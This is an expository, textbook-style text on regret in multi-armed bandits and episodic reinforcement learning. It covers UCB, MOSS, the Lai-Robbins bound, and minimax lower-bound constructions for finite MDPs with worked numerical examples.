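# Regret in Episodic Reinforcement Learning: How Fast an Agent Can Learn from Bandit Feedback

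## Regret, exploration and the episodic setting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, observes where the action led and acts again. Classical control theory assumes a known model of the environment and computes the best behaviour from it. A reinforcement learning agent isn't given that model, so it has to learn by acting, and some of its actions turn out badly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The usual measure of what the agent loses while learning is regret, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe as the performance lost by using a learning policy instead of an optimal one from the outset.

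The mathematics of regret developed around the multi-armed bandit problem, in which the environment is little more than a row of slot machines. Much of what holds there carries over to agents that act over many steps, so this section starts with bandits.

### The bandit problem

In the multi-armed bandit problem, which Herbert Robbins formulated in 1952, an agent faces A slot machines, or "arms". Arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with an average $\mu_i$ that the agent does not know. The agent pulls one arm at a time, K times in all, and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, a restriction called bandit feedback. A company choosing between two website layouts is in much the same position, since each visitor sees only one of them.

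Write $\mu^*$ for the largest average and $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the gap of arm i, the amount a single pull of it loses on average. If $N_i(K)$ counts the pulls of arm i, the regret is

$$R_K = K\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_{i_k}\Big] = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_i(K)],$$

where $i_k$ is the arm chosen on pull k. The second form does most of the work in proofs. To bound regret, it is enough to bound how often the agent pulls each bad arm.

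Take two arms that pay 1 or 0, with success rates 0.45 and 0.55, and a budget of 10,000 pulls. The obvious plan is to try each arm m times and then commit to whichever did better. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, analyse plans of this kind. The expected cost is

$$\Delta\,\big[\,m + (K-2m)\,P_{\text{wrong}}(m)\,\big],$$

where $P_{\text{wrong}}(m)$ is the probability that the worse arm looks better after m pulls of each. The normal approximation supplies that probability. The difference between the two sample averages has mean 0.1 and, if one rounds the variance of a single pull from 0.2475 to 1/4, standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2m}$.

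| Trial pulls of each arm, m | Chance of committing to the worse arm | Cost of the trial | Expected cost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 2.5 | 238.6 | 241 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 10 | 77.1 | 87 |
| 400 | 0.23% | 40 | 2.2 | 42 |
| 2,500 | negligible | 250 | 0 | 250 |

A short trial incurs little regret itself but leaves the agent with a one-in-four chance of spending its remaining pulls on the wrong arm. A long trial reliably identifies the better arm but wastes thousands of pulls. Regret is lowest near m = 280, at about 36.

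Pulling each arm 280 times is best only for a gap of 0.1. If the success rates were 0.49 and 0.51, the best trial would be about 1,300 pulls of each arm, with a regret of 49, while stopping at 280 would give a regret of 66. Using 1,300 pulls of each arm in the first problem gives a regret of 130, where 36 was possible. An agent that does not know the gap cannot tune m to it. If it picks m from K and A alone, its regret is higher, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) derives a regret bound of order $K^{2/3}(A\log K)^{1/3}$ for this plan.

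Letting the data decide when to commit reduces regret, but never committing reduces it further. Garivier and colleagues worked out the exact long-run regret for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. When the agent knows the gap Δ, the regret is about $4\log K/\Delta$ for the best fixed-length trial, $\log K/\Delta$ for a trial that stops when the evidence is strong enough, and $\log K/(2\Delta)$ for a strategy that never commits. When the agent does not know the gap, the best strategy that commits has regret of about $4\log K/\Delta$, and the best that never commits has $2\log K/\Delta$. In both cases, commitment doubles the lowest achievable regret. Intuitively, an agent that has committed can no longer react if an arm that looked good early starts to do worse.

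### Optimism, and two rates that are both right

The upper-confidence-bound rule, UCB, mixes exploration and exploitation on every pull. It computes an index for each arm and pulls the arm whose index is largest:

$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log K}{N_i}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward from arm i so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and the square root is the exploration bonus. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random draws strays from its mean, every index stays above the true mean of its arm for the whole run with probability at least 1 − 1/K, so the agent acts on optimistic estimates. An arm can have the largest index because it is good or because the agent knows little about it. Pulling a good arm adds little or no regret, and pulling a little-known arm shrinks its bonus.

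The lecture notes *Bandit theory, part I* (2016) give the regret proof in a few lines. Suppose every sample average lies within one bonus of the truth. Once a bad arm has had $8\log K/\Delta_i^2$ pulls, its bonus is at most $\Delta_i/2$. Its index is then at most $\mu_i + \Delta_i/2 + \Delta_i/2 = \mu^*$, while the index of the best arm sits at or above $\mu^*$, so the agent stops pulling the bad arm. Each of those pulls cost $\Delta_i$, which gives

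$$R_K \le 2 + \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{8\log K}{\Delta_i}.$$

Arms that are nearly as good as the best cause more regret than clearly worse ones. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that as the gap $\Delta$ shrinks, the regret from each mistaken pull falls in proportion to $\Delta$, but the number of pulls needed to detect the gap grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so the total regret grows as $1/\Delta$.

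Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Their theorem covers every strategy that pulls bad arms fewer than $K^a$ times in the long run, for every a > 0 and on every problem. (Some such condition is necessary. The strategy "always pull arm 1" has zero regret whenever arm 1 happens to be best.) For arms that pay 0 or 1, any such strategy satisfies

$$\liminf_{K\to\infty} \frac{R_K}{\log K} \ge \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} + p\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

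The quantity kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one draw from an arm with success rate p provides against the hypothesis that the rate is q. It takes about $\log K/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ pulls to rule out, with enough confidence, that arm i is as good as the best one. For rates of 0.45 and 0.55, the asymptotic lower bound on regret is about 4.98 log K, or about 46 at K = 10,000.

The tuned trial above had a regret of 36, which is below this lower bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit of large K and strategies that don't know the gap, whereas the tuned trial used the gap. Garivier and colleagues point out that algorithms in simulations often do better than the Lai–Robbins formula because it describes the limit of large K. The UCB bound, with its constant of 8, is also far from tight here, at 739. More careful versions of UCB reduce the constant to 1/2, the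 best possible for rewards between 0 and 1.

Alongside the logarithmic rate there is another, of order $\sqrt{AK}$, which is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any algorithm. Both are true, and a small thought experiment from *Bandit theory, part I* shows how they fit together. One arm succeeds half the time. A second succeeds at rate 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, and the agent does not know which. Let t be the expected number of pulls of the second arm in the world where it is worse; those pulls cost Δt. After t observations the agent still misjudges the arm with probability of order $e^{-t\Delta^2}$, and in the other world each misjudgement costs Δ per pull. The regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to at least roughly

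$$\Delta\,\min_t\big(t + K e^{-t\Delta^2}\big) \approx \frac{\log(K\Delta^2)}{\Delta}.$$

Lai and Robbins fix the arms, and therefore the gap Δ, and let K grow, which gives a regret bound of order $\log K/\Delta$. A worst-case analysis fixes K first and then looks for the gap that makes the bound largest. That gap is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, where the logarithmic factor is constant and the bound is of order $\sqrt{K}$. Because the worst gap shrinks as K grows, no single problem remains the worst one.

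With a gap of $\Delta = 0.01$ and $K = 10{,}000$ pulls, the formula $\log K/(2\Delta)$ gives a regret of about 460, but an agent that pulled the wrong arm every time would have a regret of only 100. The logarithmic rate describes this problem only once $K$ is well past $1/\Delta^2 = 10{,}000$.

### MOSS and the missing logarithm

UCB nearly attains the worst-case rate. Arms with gaps below a threshold d together add at most dK to the regret, and each other arm adds at most about $8\log K/d$. Choosing d to balance these terms gives regret of order $\sqrt{AK\log K}$, a factor $\sqrt{\log K}$ above the lower bound. The extra factor arises because the logarithm in the bonus stays at log K no matter how often an arm has been pulled.

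Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed it in 2009 with an algorithm called MOSS, for "minimax optimal strategy in the stochastic case". ("Minimax" refers to the best algorithm's regret on its worst problem.) MOSS is UCB with the index

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{4}{N_i}\log^{+}\!\Big(\frac{K}{A N_i}\Big)}, \qquad \log^+(x) = \log\max\{1,x\}.$$

The visit count now also appears inside the logarithm. In the two-arm example, UCB's logarithm stays at 9.2, while the MOSS logarithm falls from 6.2 after ten pulls of an arm to 1.6 after 1,000 and zero after 5,000.

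An arm with gap Δ now needs only about $\log(K\Delta^2/A)/\Delta^2$ pulls, so it contributes about $\log(K\Delta^2/A)/\Delta$ to the regret. At the worst-case gap, which is of order $\sqrt{A/K}$, the logarithm is a constant and the arm contributes about $\sqrt{K/A}$. The total over A arms is therefore of order $\sqrt{AK}$, without a logarithmic factor.

The smaller bonus no longer guarantees that the best arm's index stays above its true mean, so the UCB proof fails. The MOSS proof instead bounds how far the index falls below the mean. The probability that it ever falls more than $x$ below is at most $15A/(Kx^2)$, so the expected largest shortfall is of order $\sqrt{A/K}$. Over $K$ pulls, a shortfall of that size adds regret of order $\sqrt{AK}$, the same order as the bound.

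MOSS is optimal in the worst case, but UCB has lower regret on some problems. Suppose there are A arms and K = A³ pulls, one bad arm has gap 1/A, and all the other bad arms have gap 1. UCB's regret is of order A log A. The MOSS bonus vanishes after K/A = A² pulls of an arm, which is about as many as it takes to tell the best arm from the one with gap 1/A. The agent can then settle on the worse of the two, which makes its regret of order A².

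The trick also works for problems with many states, but extending it takes considerable extra work. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) attribute the extra logarithmic factors in all earlier worst-case bounds for episodic reinforcement learning to the fixed logarithm in the bonus.

### From one state to an episode

Pulling a slot machine's arm changes only what the agent knows, but in most problems an action also changes the situation in which the agent acts next. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

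*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) describes the episodic setting with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. Each episode begins in a state $s_1$ drawn from a fixed distribution. At each step h, the agent sees its state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state drawn from $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$. Because $P_h$ can vary with h, the same action in the same state can have different consequences at different steps. Papers call such transitions time-inhomogeneous, non-stationary or stage-dependent. Many analyses, including that of Zamir and colleagues, assume the reward function is known, so the agent has to learn only the transitions.

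A policy $\pi$ now picks an action for each state and step. Two functions measure how good it is. $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode for an agent in state s that follows π. $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same thing for an agent that first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The best policy has values $V_h^*$ and $Q_h^*$, and an agent that knew the transitions could compute them backwards from the end. Set $V_{H+1}^* = 0$ and, for h = H, H − 1, …, 1,

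$$Q_h^*(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^*(s'), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a).$$

This is the Bellman equation, and the procedure is backward induction. The optimal policy takes the action with the largest $Q_h^*$ in each state. Domingues and colleagues note that a policy that uses the whole history cannot beat the best policy that depends only on the current state and step. A learning algorithm still uses the history to change its policy from one episode to the next.

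A two-step problem shows what is new compared with the bandit. There are two states, x and y. At step 2 the best available reward is 0.4 in x and 1 in y. At step 1 the agent is in x. Action a pays 0.4 and leaves the agent in x. Action b pays nothing, moves the agent to y with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in x. Backward induction gives $V_2^*(x) = 0.4$ and $V_2^*(y) = 1$, and then

- $Q_1^*(x,a) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$
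- $Q_1^*(x,b) = 0 + 0.7\times 1 + 0.3\times 0.4 = 0.82$

So b is the better action by 0.02, although it gives no immediate reward. If b led to y with probability below 2/3 instead of 0.7, a would be better. Even to estimate this probability with a standard error as small as the gap between 0.7 and 2/3, the agent has to try b about 190 times, and trying a doesn't help.

An episodic problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps has $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, that is $2^{100}$ policies. A bandit algorithm that treated each policy as an arm would have regret that grows with the square root of this number. The same problem has only $HSA = 200$ combinations of step, state and action, and the rewards and transitions at those combinations determine the value of every policy. Episodic algorithms keep their regret manageable by making estimates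 for these 200 combinations and using them to plan, either explicitly or through the Q-function.

### Regret over episodes

Before episode k the agent settles on a policy $\pi^k$. The regret after K episodes is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\Big],$$

where $s_1^k$ is the starting state of episode k. The formula compares expected values, so a lucky run of transitions within an episode does not count in the agent's favour. Each episode contributes at most H. A bandit is the special case S = H = 1.

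The bandit formula, gap times number of pulls, has a counterpart here. Define the suboptimality gap $\Delta_h(s,a) = V_h^*(s) - Q_h^*(s,a)$, the value lost by taking action a once and acting optimally from then on. Switching a policy's choices to the optimal ones one step at a time shows that

$$V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Delta_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Regret is again the sum of the gaps of the actions the agent takes. In the two-step problem, a policy that plays *a* at the first step loses 0.02 per episode.

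Reg(K) is a random quantity because the policies depend on what the agent observed in earlier episodes. Theorems about it therefore come in several kinds, and comparing results of different kinds can mislead.

Expected regret averages Reg(K) over all this randomness with the MDP held fixed. The minimax rate is the expected regret of the best algorithm on its worst MDP. A high-probability bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most B(δ)", where B usually grows with log(1/δ). One can turn the second kind into the first. When the good event fails, regret is still at most HK, so

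$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(K)] \le B(\delta) + \delta HK.$$

With δ = 1/(HK) the last term is 1, but log(1/δ) becomes log(HK). The conversion adds almost nothing to the bound if one ignores logarithms, but it is an obstacle for anyone trying to remove them, as Zamir and colleagues were.

Bayesian regret is expected regret averaged over a prior distribution on the unknown MDP. An expected-regret bound that holds for every MDP implies the same Bayesian bound for every prior. The converse is false, because an algorithm with Bayesian regret B may have regret up to 100B on a set of problems to which the prior gives 1% probability. Bayesian bounds often have shorter proofs, however. William Thompson's rule of 1933 draws a bandit problem from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm that is best in that problem. *Bandit theory, part I* proves in about half a page that the rule has Bayesian regret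 of at most $\sqrt{AK\log A}$ for every prior.

Regret is sublinear when the average loss per episode, Reg(K)/K, goes to zero. With regret of order $\sqrt K$, four times as many episodes halve the average loss. Some reasonable-looking rules have linear regret. An agent that keeps pulling a random arm on 10% of its pulls, and the better arm otherwise, loses an average of 0.005 per pull on the 0.45-versus-0.55 problem. Over 10,000 pulls it loses 50, about what the Lai–Robbins formula gives. Over a million pulls it loses 5,000, while the formula gives 69. An agent with sublinear regret may still make mistakes forever, and the regret guarantee does not identify a final policy that one could trust. The section on sample complexity below covers how many episodes it takes to find such a policy.

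### What regret leaves out

Regret does not depend on how long an algorithm takes to choose each policy. The tutorial *Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ghavamzadeh, Lazaric and Pirotta, gives the planning time of the standard model-based methods as order $HS^2A$ per episode, with memory of the same order, which is practical only for small tables. Backward induction over every belief state the agent might reach can in principle minimise Bayesian regret exactly, but it is intractable for nearly all problems.

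Regret also adds up losses regardless of how they are distributed across episodes. A thousand episodes that each lose 0.01 count the same as one that loses 10. If a single bad episode can do lasting harm outside the model, regret reflects that harm only if the rewards include it, and rewards between 0 and 1 leave little room for that.

Even a low expected total regret can hide rare runs with very large regret. Consider a crude model of a two-arm algorithm that misidentifies the better arm with probability δ. Its regret is ΔK when it does and $\log(1/\delta)/\Delta$ otherwise. With Δ = 0.1 and K = 10,000, setting δ = 1/(KΔ²) = 1/100 roughly minimises expected regret, at 56, but one run in a hundred loses the full 1,000. Setting δ to one in a million makes that loss extremely rare but raises expected regret to 138. Which setting is better depends on who bears the loss. *Regret Tail Characterization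 of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) gives the example of clinical trials, where a high-regret run means that many patients received the inferior treatment.

A high-probability bound describes only a single point of the regret distribution, and the user has to choose δ in advance. For episodic algorithms that use optimism, *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead bounds the probability that Reg(K) exceeds x for all x above the expected regret. Its algorithms have a tuning parameter that trades expected regret against the range over which the tail falls off quickly, much as in the crude model.

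There are limits to how thin the tail can get. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the average regret over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, a measure that comes from finance. For α above 3/4 and large K, there is a prior under which every algorithm has tail regret of at least

$$\frac{H-1}{2\sqrt6}\sqrt{AK\log\frac{1}{4(1-\alpha)}}.$$

The bound grows slowly as the tail gets more extreme, rising by about 31% from the worst 1% of outcomes to the worst 0.1%.

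### Notation and conversions

Papers in this field use the same letters for different things. The symbols below keep one meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S, A | number of states, number of actions |
| H | steps per episode |
| K | number of episodes (in a bandit, number of pulls) |
| T = HK | total number of steps |
| $P_h$, $r_h$ | transition probabilities and rewards (between 0 and 1) at step h |
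| $\pi^k$ | policy the agent plays in episode k |
| $V_h$, $Q_h$ | expected reward from step h to the end, from a state, or from a state and action |
| $\Delta_h(s,a)$ | suboptimality gap |
| δ | probability that a guarantee fails |
| ε | permitted shortfall from the optimal value |
| O, Ω | at most, at least, up to a constant factor |
| Õ | like O, but also hiding logarithmic factors |

The minimax rates, up to constants, are these.

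| Setting | In episodes | In total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit (S = H = 1) | $\sqrt{AK}$ | $\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Same transitions at every step | $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Step-dependent transitions (the default here) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ |

Domingues and colleagues write T for the number of episodes, so their $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ is $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ in this notation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use T = HK, so their $H\sqrt{SAT}$ is the same rate. Bandit papers tend to write T for the number of pulls and n or K for the number of arms. Some papers cap an episode's total reward at 1 instead of H, and rescaling the rewards to match divides every rate by H.

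The last two rows differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$ because, when transitions change from step to step, an agent that has learned what an action does at step 3 must still learn what it does at step 4. Each state then counts as $H$ separate states, and replacing $S$ with $HS$ in $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ gives $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The same substitution turns an algorithm for step-independent transitions into one for the general case. The next section gives a separate proof that no algorithm can do better than these rates.

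The rate is informative only when it is below HK, the largest possible regret, which requires K to exceed HSA. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that means more than 800 episodes. After 100,000 episodes, the rate is about 179,000, or 1.8 per episode out of a possible 20, ignoring constant factors.

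## Lower bounds: problems that are hard for every learner

A lower bound on regret applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented and those with unlimited computing time. To prove one, it is enough to find a family of problems such that every algorithm incurs at least a certain amount of regret on at least one of them. The main difficulty is choosing the family. The combination lock, the best-known hard problem in reinforcement learning, is hard only for agents that explore at random, so it can't be used to prove such a bound.

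### The combination lock

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, describe an episodic version of the combination lock and trace the idea back at least to Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons in 1993. Every episode starts in a state s\*. During the first H/2 steps, one action a\* keeps the agent in s\*, and any other action sends it to a random other state, from which it cannot return. During the second half, no action changes the state, and the agent collects a reward of 1 per step if it is still in s\* and nothing otherwise. The optimal policy plays a\* throughout and earns H/2, while a policy that takes any other action in the first half earns zero.

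Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and, after each step, moves the entry it just used towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Suppose every entry starts at zero and the agent explores with the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the largest estimate. On the lock, the agent sees no reward until it has made H/2 correct choices in a row, so every estimate stays at zero until then. If the agent breaks ties at random, it plays uniformly random actions, and an episode succeeds with probability $A^{-H/2}$. Breaking ties by a fixed rule doesn't help, because on a lock whose correct action differs from the rule's choice, the agent finds that action only in its random steps, with probability ε/A each time. The agent therefore loses about H/2 per episode until roughly $A^{H/2}$ episodes have passed.

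After the first success, the agent still has to find the whole sequence by chance again before a\* looks better than the alternatives even at step H/2, because a Q-learning update carries value back by only one step.

Now suppose the agent remembers, for each step, which actions took it out of s\*, and never repeats them. It can make at most A − 1 mistakes at each of H/2 steps, and each mistake spoils one episode.

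| Actions A | Steps H | Episodes for random search, about $A^{H/2}$ | Failed episodes with a record of mistakes, at most $(A-1)H/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.0 million | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 50 |

The second agent has an unfair advantage, since it treats s\* as the place to be before it has seen any reward there. Without that hint an agent has to investigate the other states too. But there are only HSA combinations of step, state and action to investigate, and an exploration bonus like the one in UCB steers the agent through them. Jin and colleagues prove that Q-learning with such a bonus has regret of order at most $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, up to logarithms, on every episodic problem. On a lock, that means the average loss per episode falls below H/4, half of what the lock is worth, once K is of order $H^3SA$. With S = 10, A = 2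 and H = 100 that is 20 million episodes, before constants and logarithms, against $10^{15}$ for random search. (At H = 40 the same guarantee is no better than random search, at 1.3 million episodes against 1.0 million. It is a worst-case guarantee and very loose on locks.)

The correct path is deterministic, so a learner that explores well incurs no more regret once it finds the combination, and its total regret stays bounded however many episodes it runs. For every algorithm's regret to grow like $\sqrt K$, the agent must be able to reach any state easily but still struggle to tell which action is best, which requires noisy outcomes.

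### One biased coin among many

Domingues and colleagues built a family of this kind. Each episode starts in a waiting state, where the agent can stay for a limited time. When it leaves, it enters the root of a tree in which every state has A branches and each action deterministically selects one, so the agent can reach any leaf. At the leaf it takes one more action, which sends it to either a good state or a bad state, where it remains until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the bad state gives none.

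For almost every choice, the odds of reaching the good state are even. The exception is one secret triple (h\*, ℓ\*, a\*) of a step, a leaf and an action:

$$P_h(\text{good}\mid \ell, a) = \tfrac12 + \eta\,\mathbf 1\{(h,\ell,a) = (h^*,\ell^*,a^*)\}.$$

Domingues and colleagues write ε for the extra probability, but we use η below because ε already stands for the permitted shortfall from the optimal value.

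The optimal policy leaves the waiting state at the secret time, goes to leaf ℓ\* and takes action a\*. Rewards in the good state begin only after the last possible arrival at a leaf, so waiting loses no reward and all other departure times are equally good.

An episode in this problem is a single pull of a bandit arm. The agent picks a departure time, a leaf and an action, and a coin flip decides whether it gets paid. The outcome carries no information about any other triple. With w departure times and L leaves, the number of arms is $M = wLA$. At least a quarter of the S states are leaves, and w can be a third of H, so M is of order HSA. If it takes d steps to get from the waiting state to a leaf, a success pays $m = H - w - d$, which is of order H. The worst-case regret of a bandit with M arms and payoffs between 0 and 1 is of order $\sqrt{MK}$, and with payoffs of order H it becomes

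$$H\sqrt{HSAK} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

Of the three factors of H under the root, two come from the size of the payoff and the third from the choice of departure time.

This problem is hard even for an agent that knows the tree, the rewards and the value of η, and lacks only the secret triple. On the lock, by contrast, an agent that knew the map would have nothing left to learn.

### The proof

The analogy with bandits suggests the rate, and Domingues and colleagues prove it directly. They compare M worlds, one for each possible secret triple x, with a blank world in which every coin is fair. Let $N_x$ be the number of the K episodes in which the agent plays triple x, and let $\mathbb E_x$ and $\mathbb E_0$ denote averages in world x and in the blank world.

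In world x, playing x earns mη more on average than playing anything else. The regret is therefore

$$R_x = Km\eta\Big(1 - \frac{\mathbb E_x[N_x]}{K}\Big).$$

An algorithm can have zero regret in one particular world by always playing the same triple, so the proof looks at the average over all the worlds. The worst world is at least as bad as the average one:

$$\max_x R_x \ \ge\ Km\eta\Big(1 - \frac{1}{MK}\sum_x \mathbb E_x[N_x]\Big).$$

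The remaining step is to show that the sum is small, meaning that no algorithm can play x often in world x for most values of x.

In the blank world this is plain arithmetic. The agent plays exactly one triple per episode, so the counts $\mathbb E_0[N_x]$ add up to K and the average triple gets K/M plays. The behaviour of the agent in world x can differ from its behaviour in the blank world only as far as its observations differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that difference. For a single coin flip it is the quantity kl(p, q) from the bandit lower bound. For a whole history it is a sum over all steps, states and actions, in which each term is the expected number of visits times the divergence of one visit. World x and the blank world have the same transitions everywhere except at x, so only one term survives:

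$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{blank},\, x) = \mathbb E_0[N_x]\cdot \mathrm{kl}\big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12+\eta\big) \le 4\eta^2\,\mathbb E_0[N_x] \qquad (\eta \le \tfrac14).$$

The visits in this formula are those in the blank world, where all the coins are fair. If the agent rarely plays x there, it collects little evidence that x is special in the world where it is.

Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on behaviour. If two worlds have divergence v, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $\sqrt{v/2}$. Taking the quantity to be the share of episodes spent on x gives

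$$\frac{\mathbb E_x[N_x]}{K} \le \frac{\mathbb E_0[N_x]}{K} + \sqrt2\,\eta\sqrt{\mathbb E_0[N_x]}.$$

Now sum over x. The first terms on the right add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square roots add up to at most $\sqrt{MK}$, which is the case where the agent spreads its plays evenly. Putting this into the average regret gives

$$\max_x R_x \ \ge\ Km\eta\Big(1 - \frac1M - \sqrt2\,\eta\sqrt{\frac KM}\Big).$$

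The bound holds for any η up to 1/4, and whoever proves the theorem gets to choose it, like the gap in the worst-case bandit bound. The best choice is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\sqrt{\frac MK}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \max_x R_x \ge \frac{m}{4\sqrt2}\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)^2\sqrt{MK}.$$

The rest is bookkeeping. Set w = H/3 and require d ≤ H/3, so that m is at least H/3. With L ≥ S/4, the number of triples M is at least HSA/12. The squared factor is at least 1/2. Multiplying these together gives, for every algorithm and every K ≥ HSA, a problem in the family with expected regret

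$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(K)] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{48\sqrt6}\sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

The condition K ≥ HSA ensures that η is at most 1/4. The argument bounds regret averaged over the M worlds, so the lower bound also applies to Bayesian regret, even for an agent that starts with the correct uniform prior over those worlds. The same family of worlds yields a lower bound on the number of episodes needed to find a good policy.

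### A small example

For S = 10, A = 2, H = 10 and K = 1,000,000, $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ is about 141,000, and dividing by 48√6 ≈ 118 gives about 1,200. The largest possible regret is HK = 10,000,000, so the theorem implies that every algorithm has regret of at least 0.012% of this maximum on some problem of this size.

The figure is small partly because the constant is crude. With ten states, the tree has seven, in layers of one, two and four, so L = 4 leaves and d = 3. Allowing w = 3 departure times leaves m = 4 paying steps. There are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 triples, and the formula before the bookkeeping gives a regret of about 3,180. The extra probability η is 0.00166. An agent that spreads its million episodes evenly plays each triple about 41,700 times. The standard error of each estimated success rate is then 0.0025, which is larger than the difference η it is trying to detect. An agent that never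 played the secret triple would have a regret of about 6,640, so the bound is nearly half of that.

Neither number is a prediction for a typical problem of this size, but the scaling carries over. For example, doubling H multiplies the unavoidable loss by about 2.8. Zamir and colleagues found an algorithm that attains $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ up to a constant for large K, so only the constant is still unknown in that case.

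### When the tree does not fit

The theorem assumes that S ≥ 6, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 3d, and that the S − 3 tree states form a full tree. With two actions, a full tree is possible only for certain sizes, such as S = 6, 10, 18 or 34. For other sizes, Domingues and colleagues build a balanced tree from half of the available states, use some of the rest to bring all the leaves to the same depth, and merge any leftovers into the good or bad state. The tree still has at least (S − 3)/8 leaves, so only the constant in the bound changes.

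The condition on depth matters more. The example above has d = 3 and H = 10, which just satisfies it, while the same ten states with H = 8 would not. In general d is about $\log_A S$. If an episode is too short to walk down the tree and still collect a reward of order H, the construction has to use a smaller tree, and the bound becomes of order

$$\sqrt{\min\big(S,\,A^{H/3-2}\big)\,H^3AK}.$$

With A = 4 and H = 12, at most 16 states count in this version of the bound, however many the problem has. For S = 1,000, this makes the bound weaker than the usual rate by a factor of about 8.

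*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that very short episodes are no easier, using a construction that has no tree. Its building block has a live state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a dead state, which gives no reward for the rest of the episode. In the live state, every action leads to the dead state with probability about 1/H, except that at each step one secret action lowers that probability by a small amount θ/H².

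A wrong choice at step h lowers the expected reward by roughly θ/H² times the H − h steps that remain, so wrong choices at all H steps lower it by an amount of order θ per episode. An event of probability 1/H has variance of about 1/H, so detecting a change of θ/H² in its probability takes about $(1/H)/(\theta^2/H^4) = H^3/\theta^2$ observations of an action, and there are A actions to compare. Chen and colleagues prove that until episode $H^3A/(18\theta^2)$ the agent, averaged over the possible secrets, still picks a wrong action at least a third of the time. Setting this episode number equal to K gives θ of order $\sqrt{H^3A/K}$ and regret, θK, of order $\sqrt{H^3AK}$.

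For S states, they take S/2 separate copies of the two-state problem, each with its own secrets, and start every episode in a random copy. What the agent learns in one copy is useless in the others. Each copy gets about 2K/S episodes, and the total is

$$\frac S2\sqrt{H^3A\cdot\frac{2K}{S}} = \sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{2}}.$$

The result holds, up to a constant, for every S ≥ 2, A ≥ 3, H ≥ 2 and K ≥ 1, with the bound capped at HK. With a random starting state, the agent doesn't need to walk through a tree, so the depth condition is unnecessary. A fixed start followed by one random transition has the same effect but uses up one step. The capped bound also covers the range K < HSA, which the tree proof leaves out. In that range the regret is of order HK, so an agent can't avoid losing a constant fraction of the available reward in roughly its first HSA episodes.

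The tree family is still easier to picture, and its constant is better. In the two-state case, the explicit constant of Chen and colleagues is about 1/815, compared with 1/118 for the tree family.

### The same transitions at every step

When an action in a given state has the same consequences at every step, the construction can't rely on an unknown departure time. Domingues and colleagues therefore remove the waiting state and start the agent at the root of the tree. Each arm is now a pair of a leaf and an action, so there are LA arms, which is of order SA. Payoffs are still of order H, so the bound is of order $H\sqrt{SAK} = \sqrt{H^2SAK}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$ than when the consequences can change between steps.

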